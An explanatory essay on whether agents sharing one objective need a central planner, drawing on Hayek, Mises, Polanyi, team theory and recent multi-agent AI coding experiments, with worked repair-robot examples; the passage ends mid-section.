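# Does a single shared objective for a multi-agent system require centralised control?

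## What the question asks

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers (robots, computer programs, firms, people) whose actions together produce one outcome. Often somebody wants that outcome to do well on a single measure, such as cost or delay. Economists, control engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether this requires a central planner. On one view it does, and the planner must choose for everybody while lacking most of what the agents know. On the opposing view, agents can all serve one goal while each decides for itself, using its own methods and its own beliefs about the world.

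### A fleet of repair robots

Suppose a company runs an electricity network and keeps a fleet of robots to repair it after storms. The company judges the fleet only by the total hours that its lines are without power, not by how tidy the work is or how many repairs each robot makes. A dispatcher in a control room could collect reports and send every robot to a site, or each robot could choose its next site from what it sees and hears, without a dispatcher. In both cases, the company would measure the total hours from the same meters.

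Each robot is an agent because it observes something and chooses among actions. The dead hours are the shared objective, the single measure, common to every agent, by which the company judges their joint outcome. Under centralised control, one decision-maker chooses every agent's actions or directs the agents while they work. Under decentralised control, each agent chooses its own actions from what it knows, and no agent directs the others. Belabbas (2011), in *Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and information flow*, makes nearly the same distinction: the parts of a decentralised system make their own decisions, using information that may be incomplete.

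*Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes the practical problems of using either a central controller or separate controllers for a team of drones. A central controller needs a link to every drone, and its computing load grows at least with the square of the number of drones. Separate controllers are simpler, but each must handle neighbours that come and go and radio links that fail.

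Local information is what one agent knows and the others, or a centre, do not. For example, a robot at a fallen pole can see that the insulator has cracked, and nobody else knows until it reports this. An agent's world model is its beliefs about how the world works and what its actions will cause. Two robots can read the same voltage off the same meter, yet one expects the breaker to hold while the other expects a second fault. A radio message can tell the dispatcher about the insulator, but it will not by itself settle the disagreement about the breaker. A team is a group whose members all have the same objective but may have different information. The economist Roy Radner (2018) defines a team more narrowly in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, requiring common beliefs as well as common interests, so the two robots at the breaker fall outside his definition.

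Coupling is the degree to which one agent's best action depends on what the others do. It is near zero if each robot has its own district and the districts fail separately, but high if one robot must cut the power before another can touch the cable.

Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, put a number on its effect. In one of their models *n* agents draw on a common resource. Each gains from its own action by an amount that only it can see, and bears a private cost of strength *q*. A further penalty, of strength γ, falls on the total that all of them draw. If γ is zero, an agent needs to know nothing about the others. Once γ is positive, the ideal action for each agent depends on the private conditions of all. The two researchers take the loss that the group suffers when nobody observes anything, and ask what fraction remains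 when each agent observes only its own conditions:

$$\eta = \frac{\gamma^2 (n-1)}{(q+\gamma)\,(q+\gamma(n-1))}$$

When *q* and γ are equal, two agents are left with a quarter of the loss and sixteen agents with about 47 per cent. As γ grows, the fraction approaches one, and local information alone becomes nearly worthless. (The formula assumes that one agent's conditions reveal nothing about another's.) Coupling therefore varies in degree, and the case for a centre can be strong in one system and negligible in another with the same kind of goal.

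### The problem in symbols

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the agents' actions and let $s$ be the state of the world, here the dead lines and the open roads. Let $U$ be the score, here the dead hours with a minus sign. The task is to choose the actions that maximise $U(a_1, \dots, a_n, s)$. But agent $i$ does not see $s$. It sees only a signal $y_i$, so what it can actually have is a rule $g_i$ that turns its signal into an action. The problem for the group is then

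$$\max_{g_1,\dots,g_n} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(g_1(y_1),\dots,g_n(y_n),\,s)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states that might occur, weighted by their probability. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, calls the restriction on the rules "informational feasibility": a decision cannot depend on more information than the decision-maker has. A centre that has received every signal faces a looser problem, because it may let each action depend on all of $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The $U$ is the same in both problems.

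A small example shows how much the restriction can reduce performance. Suppose a storm has brought down a trunk line, and two robots each have time for one job. Each robot also has its own branch line, which is dead with probability one half, independently of the other, and only that robot can see whether it is. Mending the trunk saves three hours of outage, and a second robot there adds nothing. Mending a dead branch saves two. A central controller that knows the state of both branches sends one robot to the trunk and the other to a dead branch if there is one. This saves five hours in three cases out of four and three hours when both branches are working, for an average of 4.5. Robots that cannot communicate do best if each mends its own branch when it is dead and otherwise goes to the trunk. This does worse than central control only when both branches are dead, because then neither robot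 mends the trunk, and it saves 4.25 hours on average.

Here, a centre can save at most fifteen minutes of outage. If collecting reports and sending orders adds more than that, the robots do better alone. But if reporting took no time or resources, the centre could never do worse than the separate rules, since it could always issue the same orders they would have produced. Arrow makes the same point about whole economies, arguing that if transmitting information used no resources, there would be no reason not to send all of it to one place and compute the best allocation at once.

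Real repairs go on for days, and each action changes what the agents will see next. Computer scientists model such problems as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines it as having one reward, which depends on the state and on all the agents' actions, and a separate set of observations for each agent. With a single agent, the model reduces to ordinary planning under uncertainty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives the example of two robots trying to meet as soon as possible, where neither controls the whole process or has a full view of the state. Engineers currently use the model too. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the agents work for a common reward, and each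 acts on its own history of actions and observations. The definition therefore combines one objective with separate decisions, without contradiction. It is harder to say whether anyone can find good decision rules for a large Dec-POMDP.

### Four jobs that "control" runs together

People use "control" for four different jobs, and much of the disagreement comes from that. Somebody has to set the objective, and somebody has to score the results against it. Somebody also makes the plan, which means dividing the work and setting the rules the agents will follow, and somebody chooses the actions while the work goes on.

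Recent writing on language-model agents tends to give several jobs to one agent, the orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In the systems that *InconLens* (2026) describes, the orchestrator also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. It often decides what each agent sees as well, which *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) lists as a feature of such designs. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) presents manager agents as a means "to ensure goal alignment" and warns that peer-to-peer systems can lack "goal-directed convergence". A reader of that literature could easily conclude that agents with a common goal need a manager.

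A single shared objective does not require centralised control. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set sixteen copies of the model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Carlini chose the goal, wrote the tests that scored the work, and gave some agents standing roles, such as documentation, but he used no orchestrator. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by placing a small file in a shared folder, so the agents did most of the planning and made all of the moment-to-moment choices.

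A team's planning can be centralised while its actions are decentralised. *Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) describes a team in which a central authority works out beforehand what each member should do, and what messages to send, for every piece of information that member might receive. The members then observe and act without anyone directing them. This counts as decentralised control, but a sceptic can fairly reply that the planner still controls the members, only in advance. Arrow, who sets up the problem in the same way, insists that "The decentralization is real", because the outcome results from many separate decisions on information that the members never pool.

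Scoring can be dispersed too. In one of Belabbas's examples, a designer wants a group of robots to form a particular shape, but tells each robot only the correct distances to some of its neighbours, so no robot knows the full objective. Each robot checks its own distances. If the designer has specified enough distances, the whole formation is correct whenever every robot's check passes, but with too few, every check can pass even though the formation is wrong.

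Many people can set an objective together even if one person controls how it is pursued. For example, the members of a housing cooperative can vote on what they want and then hire one manager to plan and direct everything.

### Same goal, separate decisions

Two of these distinctions cause most of the confusion: whether the agents have the same goal, and whether one decision-maker directs them. They are logically independent, and there are familiar examples of every combination.

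| | One decision-maker directs | Each agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal | An orchestrator splits one request among worker agents and tells them when to stop | Sixteen coding agents build one compiler, and each picks its own next task |
| Different goals | A control tower orders the take-offs of rival airlines | Firms in a market set their own output, each for its own profit |

Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory for AI, made this point in a comment on *Distributed vs centralized agents*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He thought it was misleading to use "centralized" for both a group that shares values but has no hierarchy and a hierarchy whose members don't share values, and he expected the two to have "radically different properties". Ngo answered that agents with the same values can still distrust one another, because their beliefs differ and each may be unsure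 what the others want. His reply is a good reason not to assume that the systems in the top row of the table are harmonious, but sharing values and having a hierarchy are still separate properties.

The bottom row also depends on conditions. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that a ruthless dictator could force people with conflicting aims to behave efficiently, provided he could verify what they know. Leaving everybody alone is efficient when no one's choice directly helps or harms anyone else.

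### The claim in dispute

The serious claim is that agents can pursue a shared objective *well* only under centralised control. A table of examples doesn't refute this, because it shows only that the combinations exist, which a defender of central planning can accept.

Some recent experience points that way. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin of the programming-tools company Cursor, describes agents of equal status that coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another's locks. With better locking, they still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin's team then split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out, and added a judge to decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most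 of the coordination problems. However, this is a company's report on its own product, not a controlled comparison. The new system also didn't rely on a single planner, since planners could create more planners and workers resolved their own conflicts.

Carlini's agents also got stuck when the job became one indivisible task, and all sixteen kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's changes. He fixed this by rewriting the test so that an established compiler handled most of the files, which left each agent with different bugs to fix in different files. The problem was coupling, and he reduced it by changing how he scored the work, without appointing a manager.

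"Well" also needs a standard of comparison. A centre that knows everything at once will do at least as well as any set of separate rules, as the two-robot example showed, so comparing agents with that centre doesn't settle the question. The useful comparison is between a realistic centre, which receives late and partial reports, and agents that coordinate as well as they can with the information they have. Moeller and Krishnamachari accordingly treat the designer's choice as wider than central or distributed control, because it concerns how much of the system each agent observes and how old the observations are.

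There are three positions on whether a single shared objective requires centralised control. The first is that a single goal needs a planner, no planner can know enough, and people should therefore give up the single goal. This position usually rests on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that nobody has all the knowledge scattered through a society. *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025), a personal blog post, compares a fixed, unified target for AI to central economic planning and expects it to fail in the same way. The writer Luke Drago adds that different goals are themselves useful because they lead agents to explore different parts of the world.

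Others accept that one goal needs a planner and think capable AI can be the planner. Acemoglu (2023) describes this as the hope behind "AI socialism". Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, observes that AI has reopened the debate over whether a planned economy could work.

The remaining position is that agents can share a goal without a central planner directing them as they work. It draws on team theory, the economics of groups that share an objective but not their information, and on later work such as Wolpert's *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (2003), which examines how to give each member of a collective a private aim so that the whole scores highly on a common one. Giving up the shared goal and handing it to an AI planner are opposite recommendations, but both assume that a shared goal requires a central planner.

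## The argument that one goal requires one planner

Much of the case that a shared goal requires a central planner comes from economists who opposed planning. Between 1920 and the 1940s, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that a socialist government could not run a whole economy sensibly. Both assumed that an economy with a single purpose needs a single directing authority. If they were right on both points, giving a large system a single goal is a mistake, but if they were right only that central direction fails, such a system could still pursue a single goal without a central planner.

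### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that if one mind had all the relevant information, a settled list of preferences and a full account of the available means, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of logic. He thinks no society faces that problem, because nobody ever has all this information. It exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people.

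A central planner can gather some kinds of knowledge well. Hayek admits that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, though someone would still have to choose the experts. He is concerned with what he calls knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One person knows that a machine is idle for part of the week, and another knows that a warehouse has spare stock to cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed route) are about to sail half empty. Such facts are useful only briefly, and only if the people who know them make the decision or willingly help to make it.

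If these people sent reports to a central office, Hayek argues, the office would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. The dispatcher of the repair fleet might see forty insulators in stock, when the only six of the right size are on the far side of a flooded road. Hayek also thinks that economic problems arise only because things change. Production continues because people make small adjustments every day, as when one supplier immediately replaces another that fails to deliver. An office that gathers reports, works out a new plan and sends orders back may act too late.

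The point about statistics is weaker than the point about delay because it applies only to a central office that can't handle more than totals. An office with enough sensors and computing power could take in the separate reports. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have since examined this possibility for AI.

Leaving the decision to the "man on the spot" solves only half the problem, because he doesn't know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek uses the tin market to show how such a person might learn enough. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users elsewhere economise without needing to know which happened. A few people who know of the new demand move tin towards it. Others fill the gap this leaves, and the effect spreads to substitutes for tin and then to substitutes for those. Tens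 of thousands of people use less tin, although nobody has given an order and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

Hayek also says that only individuals know how much their various ends matter. His planner therefore lacks both the facts about resources and the weights to put on different people's needs. The company with the repair robots lacks only the facts, since it has already decided that an hour without power counts the same on every line.

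### One ranking of ends, or none

The chapter on planning and democracy in Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) is mainly about how to weigh different needs against each other. Hayek says collectivists want to organise the whole of society's work towards a definite goal, which they usually call something like "the general welfare". A planner can't decide from such a phrase whether to build a clinic or a bridge. To direct everything by a single plan, the planner would need a ranking of everyone's needs that was complete enough to settle every choice. Hayek argues that no such ranking exists and that no mind could hold one. He compares people who vote for a plan without agreeing on its ends to people who set out on a journey together without agreeing on where to go.

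That chapter argues that a single plan requires a complete ranking of ends. The argument against shared goals depends on the converse, that a single ranking requires a single plan.

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, comes closer, but through his definition of an economy. In the strict sense, he says, an economy is something like a household, a farm or a firm, which uses a unitary plan to allocate its means among competing ends ranked by importance. A market order links many such economies through exchange and has no ranking of its own. Two people can trade without approving of each other's purposes, or even knowing them. Hayek calls it an error to think that people need a common scale of ends to form an order at all. His definition of an economy includes both a single ranking and a single plan, but it doesn't show that a single ranking requires a single plan.

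Hayek (1968), *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, comes closest to arguing that one goal requires one planner. He contrasts an organisation, which somebody arranges for a purpose, with a spontaneous order, which has no purpose and forms as many people follow general rules. He writes that an organisation is "the more effective method" when the organiser knows the resources and wants them to serve one ranking of ends, but that spontaneous ordering is superior when the task depends on knowledge spread among thousands or millions of people.

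The repair fleet fits neither description well. It has one ranking of ends, as an organisation does, but its knowledge is dispersed, as in a spontaneous order. Hayek leaves some room for such a case. He says an outside agency can bring about a spontaneous order by imposing rules on the order's members, even if nobody knows all the circumstances, but the agency then gives up control over the details. He also says that the head of an organisation mostly issues general instructions rather than specific orders, because the people to whom he delegates can adapt to circumstances that only they know. So even Hayek's organiser sets the purpose and assigns the roles but leaves much of the rest to others.

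### Mises and the missing prices

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, has a different objection, which concerns calculation more than reporting. He says it "goes without saying" that a community that owns all the means of production can use them only through a special body set up for that purpose. He offers no argument for this step from common ownership to a planner.

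Mises's argument starts after that point. People in such a community could still swap the consumer goods they receive, so cigars might come to trade at five cigarettes each. But the community would own all the machines and raw materials, so these would never be exchanged and would have no prices. A farmer living alone can choose between more pasture and more hunting without prices, because both take little time and he can see what each requires and yields. But using a river for electricity and extending a coal mine each involve many long processes that use different materials, and Mises thinks nobody can add up their costs without a common unit.

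Market prices provide a common unit for comparing different goods. They also reflect the valuations of everybody who trades, and a producer who runs at a loss learns from them that others can make better use of the same materials. Mises accepts that prices leave out some things people value. A man calculating the profit from a waterworks can't put a price on the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, but he can weigh that beauty directly against the profit.

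Part of this applies to any system with a single objective. The company's score tells its robots how bad an hour without power is, but not what an hour of the only crane is worth on Tuesday at noon. That depends on every other job the crane could be doing. One measure of success for the results doesn't supply values for the means. However, a dispatcher and a robot that decides for itself both need the missing number, so the difficulty doesn't favour either of them. (The economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error.)

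### The argument in five steps

Neither economist sets out the argument from goal to failure in one place, but their writings supply most of the following version.

1. A single goal for a whole system ranks every use of every resource, because any use serves the goal better than another, worse or equally well.
2. Following that ranking means comparing uses that are far apart, such as the crane's next hour in the north and the same hour in the south.
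3. A sound comparison requires all the relevant knowledge in one place.
4. Nobody can gather that knowledge in one place before it goes out of date.
5. Whoever directs the system will therefore serve the goal badly, or will have to force the others to act as the plan assumes.

The knowledge problem is the claim that nobody can gather all the knowledge a central planner would need. On its own, it is an objection only to central planning. If it is completely true, no dispatcher can run the repair fleet well, but it doesn't follow that the company should stop judging the fleet by how many hours customers go without power. That conclusion also requires the premise that uses of resources in distant places can be compared only where all the knowledge has been gathered.

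Hayek's example counts against that belief. Tin users in different trades adjust to one another's needs, though they know little about each other and nobody brings their knowledge together. He adds that even a single mind with all the data for a small economy wouldn't work through every connection again after each change. It would give each resource a number showing its importance and adjust the quantities one at a time. He thinks prices serve the same purpose when many people make the decisions.

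A defender of the argument can object that the tin users share no goal. Each wants a profit, and the price of tin reflects what buyers will pay rather than any contribution to a common purpose. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek also says that the price system depends on competition, because a producer who controls a price no longer has to adapt to it. Robots that belong to one company don't compete, and they own nothing to sell. The tin example therefore doesn't show that a team could coordinate in the same way, but people can still compare distant uses of tin without collecting all the knowledge in one place, so the argument isn't a proof.

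The claim that a goal ranks the uses of each resource is also imprecise, because a goal ranks joint outcomes. In the storm example, a robot's trip to the trunk line was worth nothing if another robot was already there. When actions are strongly coupled, the value of each depends on the others, so somebody has to consider combinations. This helps the case for a planner, who can look at all the robots at once. But twenty robots with ten possible sites each can be assigned in $10^{20}$ ways, so the planner will need shortcuts too.

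The words "or by force" depend on a separate assumption that the people in the system begin with different ends. Hayek thinks a planner must then impose a ranking of these ends, most effectively through propaganda that makes everybody believe in it. He thinks people must also accept the planner's view of the facts, because each measure depends on claims about cause and effect. He cites Sidney and Beatrice Webb's account of Soviet enterprises, where publicly doubting a plan while the work was under way counted as disloyalty.

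Members of a team already hold the objective, so nobody has to force it on them, but they could still face pressure to agree about facts. For example, a dispatcher whose plan assumes that a breaker will hold has some reason to discount the one robot that expects it to fail. This danger comes from building a single plan on a single world model, and it would arise whether or not the robots shared an objective.

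Two of Hayek's objections apply to a shared goal even without a planner. He argues that nobody can write down a complete ranking of a whole society's ends. He also says, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that people rely mostly on knowledge that others produced by accident while pursuing different aims. If everybody had pursued only the approved ends, much of that knowledge would never have been discovered.

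Both objections are weaker for smaller systems. A company can state in one sentence what it wants from a repair fleet, and the rest of the world will keep exploring other directions. Hayek accepts common ends where people agree on them. He contrasts the economic planner with a general, who during a campaign has one supreme goal and doesn't have to balance it against others. Most artificial multi-agent systems are closer to the general's position than to the planner's.

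### Reasons for thinking that a goal needs a planner

Another argument for a single planner, which doesn't rely on Hayek or Mises, is that separate choices can conflict. Suppose a district has lost power and can be resupplied from the east or the west, with a robot at each switch. Closing one switch restores the supply, but closing both causes a fault. If the robots can't communicate and nothing marks either switch as the one to use, each can only close its own with the same probability $p$. The chance that exactly one of them does so is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half, whereas a dispatcher controlling both switches would close exactly one every time.

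A standing rule that the east switch goes first would also work, provided both robots know it. Somebody has to make the rule, so the example shows a need for some planning beforehand. The need for direction during the work depends on how often events arise that the rules don't cover. The argument for one planner is therefore about efficiency, and it weakens as the agents' tasks depend less on one another.

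Hayek grants that collisions of this sort happen. He says competition doesn't adequately solve many problems of a modern town, where people live close together. He also imagines that cars might be cheaper and better if everybody had to drive the same kind, an outcome no buyer can choose alone. This is one of the better cases for a planner, but in his view it would show only that central direction is more efficient, not that it is necessary. People could gain the advantage by compulsion, do without it, or wait until technical progress removed the difficulty.

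Another reason is that someone must settle trade-offs, such as whether a hospital or a bakery gets the crane first when both want it. Hayek goes further, arguing that the ends of an economic plan can't be defined separately from the plan, because only those who know all the facts can see which ends conflict. The planner discovers the conflicts while planning and creates the ranking of ends by resolving them. If so, setting the objective can't be separated from choosing the actions, and whoever settles the trade-offs must also be the planner.

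This claim of necessity holds when the objective is incomplete. The company's measure is complete for this choice, because it counts an hour at the hospital the same as an hour at the bakery. After the first storm, the company might find that unacceptable and decide to count the hospital's hours ten times as much. The robots could then apply the new weights without asking anybody. But if a new kind of conflict arose every hour, the company would be making rulings all day, which would be hard to distinguish from directing the fleet. The amount of judgment needed depends on how often the stated objective fails to give an answer. For a government it fails constantly, which is why Hayek's point is persuasive there.

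The last reason is a matter of counting connections. If $n$ agents all report to a hub, the system needs $n$ links. If every agent is in direct contact with every other, each of the $n$ agents has $n-1$ partners, giving $n(n-1)$ links. This comparison overstates the gap, because each of the hub's links carries messages both ways and the others count each direction separately. Counting one-way channels throughout, the comparison is

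$$2n \quad \text{against} \quad n(n-1).$$

With three agents, communicating through a hub takes as many messages as communicating directly. With twenty agents, the hub takes 40 messages and direct communication takes 380. With a hundred, the totals are 200 and 9,900. A large system in which every agent must hear from every other agent therefore needs far fewer messages if it uses a hub.

But a hub doesn't have to make decisions: Carlini's sixteen coding agents coordinated through a shared folder, which only connected them. Agents also rarely need to hear from every other agent. If each of twenty robots exchanges messages only with the four whose work affects its own, the fleet needs 80 channels, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the fleet, as the number of links to a hub does. Counting links also leaves out the work of processing messages, which grows faster than the number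 of drones in the Interconnects essay's example. The link-counting argument is therefore about efficiency, and it supports a common channel more than a common planner.

### How writers on AI use the argument

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, draws on Hayek to argue against AI designs in which one system learns a model of the whole environment and plans with it. His main example is an architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Grassi objects that a single model can't have all the knowledge that people, sensors and subordinate programs hold separately, including knowledge they couldn't put into words. He calls this the "Hayekian Information Problem".

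Grassi's alternative keeps a planner and a common objective. The planner defines the system's loss, a score the agents should minimise, and specifies how their actions combine to produce it. Each agent then chooses its own action and keeps its own costs private, guided by a signal about its effect on the loss. Grassi therefore objects to giving the planner knowledge of the agents' costs and the power to choose their actions. He says his scheme would have no informational advantage if all costs were public and a planner could assign the actions.

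Grassi's guarantees still require the planner to know the loss exactly, including how every agent's action affects the result. They also require the loss to have a convenient mathematical shape with a single lowest point. The agents' private knowledge is mainly about what their actions cost them. The shipper in Hayek's essay instead knows what an action would achieve, and a planner without that knowledge couldn't write down the loss.

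*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) is about software companies rather than artificial agents, but the companies resemble a team more than a market. Gogoll reads Hayek as saying that decentralisation is an "epistemic necessity". In one example, a developer knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, and considers this a technical compromise. Managers and product owners know who the users are and what could harm them. Judging whether there is a privacy problem takes both kinds of knowledge, and usually no one person has both.

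Gogoll stresses that this can happen even when everyone means well. He also points out that there is nothing like a price to carry ethical knowledge from one role to another. He wants the company to keep its ethical aims and build better ways of passing such knowledge between roles and getting people to take it seriously. His case is a problem for anyone who thinks that removing the planner is enough, since these companies already leave many decisions to the people on the spot and the knowledge still doesn't pass between roles.

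The blog post *What do we want AI to align to?* does object to the shared goal itself. Its comparison with central economic planning relies on the assumption that one goal requires one planner if the expected failure is that the planner can't gather enough knowledge. The comparison doesn't need that assumption if the problem is that nobody can state a good target for a whole society, and Hayek's remarks about complete rankings give this version some support. Luke Drago's point that agents with different goals explore different parts of the world doesn't depend on a planner either. It is close to Hayek's claim about knowledge that people produce by accident, and both are much stronger objections to one goal for everybody than to one goal for a repair fleet.

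## The argument that a team can share a goal and decide separately

Hayek's tin users coordinate without a planner, but each seeks their own profit, so the example can't show that a team with a shared goal could do the same. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) gives an example in which everybody wants the same thing. He asks how a group of helpers could finish a very large jigsaw puzzle in the shortest possible time.

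### Polanyi's jigsaw

The helpers could divide the pieces equally and work alone, but few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. Giving each helper a full duplicate set would be little better, since the team would work at about the speed of its best member. Polanyi's solution is to let them all work on one puzzle in sight of each other. Whenever somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step that it makes possible. One helper might watch a particular stretch of the edge and a certain group of pieces. Each move takes account of all the moves before it, without anyone assigning tasks.

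Polanyi contrasts the jigsaw helpers with a group of women shelling peas, who also share a task but would shell just as many in separate rooms. A chess team would also win as many games if its members never met. Separating the members of a group is therefore a rough test of how closely their actions are coupled. A jigsaw helper in a separate room would soon have nothing useful to do. The jigsaw example therefore shows that a group can coordinate closely coupled actions towards one goal while each member chooses their own, which is a stronger result than showing that people with unrelated jobs can manage without a director.

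Polanyi goes further and claims that a single authority would "paralyse" the helpers' cooperation, because the team could then do no more than the one person directing it. That is true if a foreman picks every piece, but the helpers can still look for fits themselves if the foreman only assigns two of them to the puzzle's sky and three to its border.

The jigsaw also has advantages that many tasks lack. Everyone can see the whole puzzle, and a helper can tell at once whether a piece fits. A piece that fits correctly never has to come out, so a series of small improvements can't lead the group into a dead end. A repair robot can't see from its own site which lines the others have mended, unless the fleet keeps a common map. It may also reconnect a street and find an hour later that it has overloaded the line feeding the hospital.

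Polanyi's main subject is science, where checking is harder. Published results take the place of the half-finished puzzle. No scientist understands more than a small part of the whole, but most can judge work in the fields next to their own. Polanyi thinks these overlapping areas form chains that carry common standards from astronomy to medicine. Scientists apply the standards when they referee papers and make appointments, so authority lies "between scientists, not above them".

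This kind of checking can fail, and Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work of real merit for a time. But he also describes a case where he thinks ignoring a result did no harm. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the work but ignored it anyway, and he thinks they missed nothing by doing so.

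Polanyi's claim that science organises itself in the most efficient way possible depends on the large assumption that each scientist is already making the best contribution he can. He gives no method for finding out whether this is so, or how much better a well-informed director might do. Team theory provides a way to answer both questions, at least for simple cases.

### One payoff and a rule for each member

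The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They noted that the members of an organisation usually control different actions and have different information and goals. According to Ui's *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (2008), they thought that some interesting features of organisations come mainly from the differences in actions and information, so they gave every member the same payoff. Radner gives the theory two tasks: deciding who should control and know what, and then finding a good decision rule for each member.

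When team members share a payoff, more information can't lower the best average result they can achieve, because the member who receives it could always ignore it and keep his old rule. Ui points out that this isn't true of people with different goals. They may react to a new public fact in ways that leave the group worse off.

Gathering more information still takes time and effort. The economist Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, compares the members of a team to "well-programmed robots" and judges an organisation by its performance after subtracting the costs of its information. He argues that collecting everything centrally would be wasteful because the organisation wouldn't need much of what its members sent. In one scheme he describes, a central agent announces proposals one at a time, and each member answers only yes or no, based on what that member alone knows. The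 organisation acts on a proposal when everybody says yes. The central agent never needs a full account of any member's circumstances, but may have to make a great many announcements.

Groves and Radner (1972) studied a team in which enterprise managers make goods from scarce resources allocated by a resource manager. In the quadratic version of the problem, a single exchange of price and demand messages was as useful to the resource manager as complete information would have been.

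Whether members have the same information can also matter. Suppose two robots can either share one weather forecast or each use a different one, and all the forecasts are equally reliable. If the robots need to match each other's actions, the shared forecast is better, because when it is wrong they at least make the same mistake. If they need to do different things, separate forecasts are better, because the robots are less likely to make the same mistake. The economist Jacques Crémer proved a result of this kind in 1990. In Ui's summary, shared knowledge is better than diversified knowledge exactly when an increase in one member's action makes it more worthwhile to increase another's.

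### When rules that suit each other are the best rules

Finding the best set of rules directly requires comparing whole sets, and there may be a vast number of them. It is easier to check one member at a time, by holding everybody else's rule fixed and asking whether this member could raise the team's average payoff by changing their own. If no member could, the rules are person-by-person optimal. The best set always passes this test, since otherwise one member's change would improve it, but a poor set can pass it too.

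Two robots can resupply the district, one from the east and one from the west, but closing both switches causes a fault. Suppose the eastern supply saves three hours of outage and the western supply saves only two. If the western robot closes its switch and the eastern robot leaves its own open, neither can improve the result by acting alone. The eastern robot would cause a fault by closing its switch, and the western robot would leave the district dark by opening its own. They can save the third hour only if both change their switches at once.

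Radner showed in 1962 that, under certain conditions, a team's decision rules are the best it can have if no member can raise the average payoff by slightly changing his own rule. As Ui restates the theorem, the payoff must be concave and differentiable in the actions, whatever the state of the world, which means it has no separate peaks with a dip between them and no kinks. The average payoff must also have a finite upper limit and stay finite when members alter their rules slightly.

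A smooth hill with one peak illustrates why. If the ground at some point is level both north-south and east-west, it is level in every direction, so that point is the top. The two switches give a landscape with two peaks, so the argument fails there.

Separate decisions can also fail when the payoff has a kink. Suppose two robots are lifting a fallen pole, one at each end, and the benefit depends on the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the two ends are level. When both ends are on the ground, a robot that lifts alone uses energy and gains nothing, although both would gain by lifting together.

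The theorem covers only static teams, in which no member's action changes what another member observes. It does not cover Polanyi's jigsaw, because every piece a helper places changes what the others can see. For static teams that meet the conditions, nobody has to search through whole sets of rules. If the payoff is also quadratic with a single peak and all the uncertain quantities are jointly normal (they follow bell curves), there is one best set of rules and it is linear, meaning that each member multiplies what he observes by fixed numbers and adds a constant.

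### Two robots on one line

A small problem of this type shows when separate decisions beat a centre. Two robots set the voltage regulators on neighbouring stretches of line. The ideal setting for each stretch depends on damage that only the robot there can see. Call the ideal settings $t_1$ and $t_2$, measured from the normal setting, and call the settings that the robots choose $a_1$ and $a_2$. The targets $t_1$ and $t_2$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so a robot learns nothing about its neighbour's target from its own. The company scores both robots on a single loss, which they should make as small as possible:

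$$L = (a_1-t_1)^2 + (a_2-t_2)^2 + k(a_1-a_2)^2.$$

The first two terms measure how far each setting is from its ideal. The last term measures the mismatch between the settings, and $k$ is the strength of the coupling.

If the robots can't communicate, robot 1 knows $t_1$ but can only expect its neighbour's setting to be zero on average. Its best choice balances the two errors:

$$(a_1-t_1)+k(a_1-0)=0, \quad\text{so}\quad a_1=\frac{t_1}{1+k}.$$

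The same reasoning applies to Robot 2. With $k=1$, each robot moves halfway from the normal setting to its own target. The loss is smooth and convex with a single minimum, so by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules does better.

A centre that knows both targets would choose settings whose sum is $t_1+t_2$ and whose difference is $(t_1-t_2)/(1+2k)$. Suppose each target is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $k=1$ as before. Half the time the targets are the same. The centre then sets both regulators to their targets and loses nothing, while the separate robots move each regulator only halfway to its target and lose 0.5. When the targets are opposite, the centre moves each regulator a third of the way to its target and loses 4/3, while the robots lose 1.5. On average, the robots lose 1 and the fully informed centre loses 2/3. A centre with no information about the targets leaves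 both regulators at zero and loses 2.

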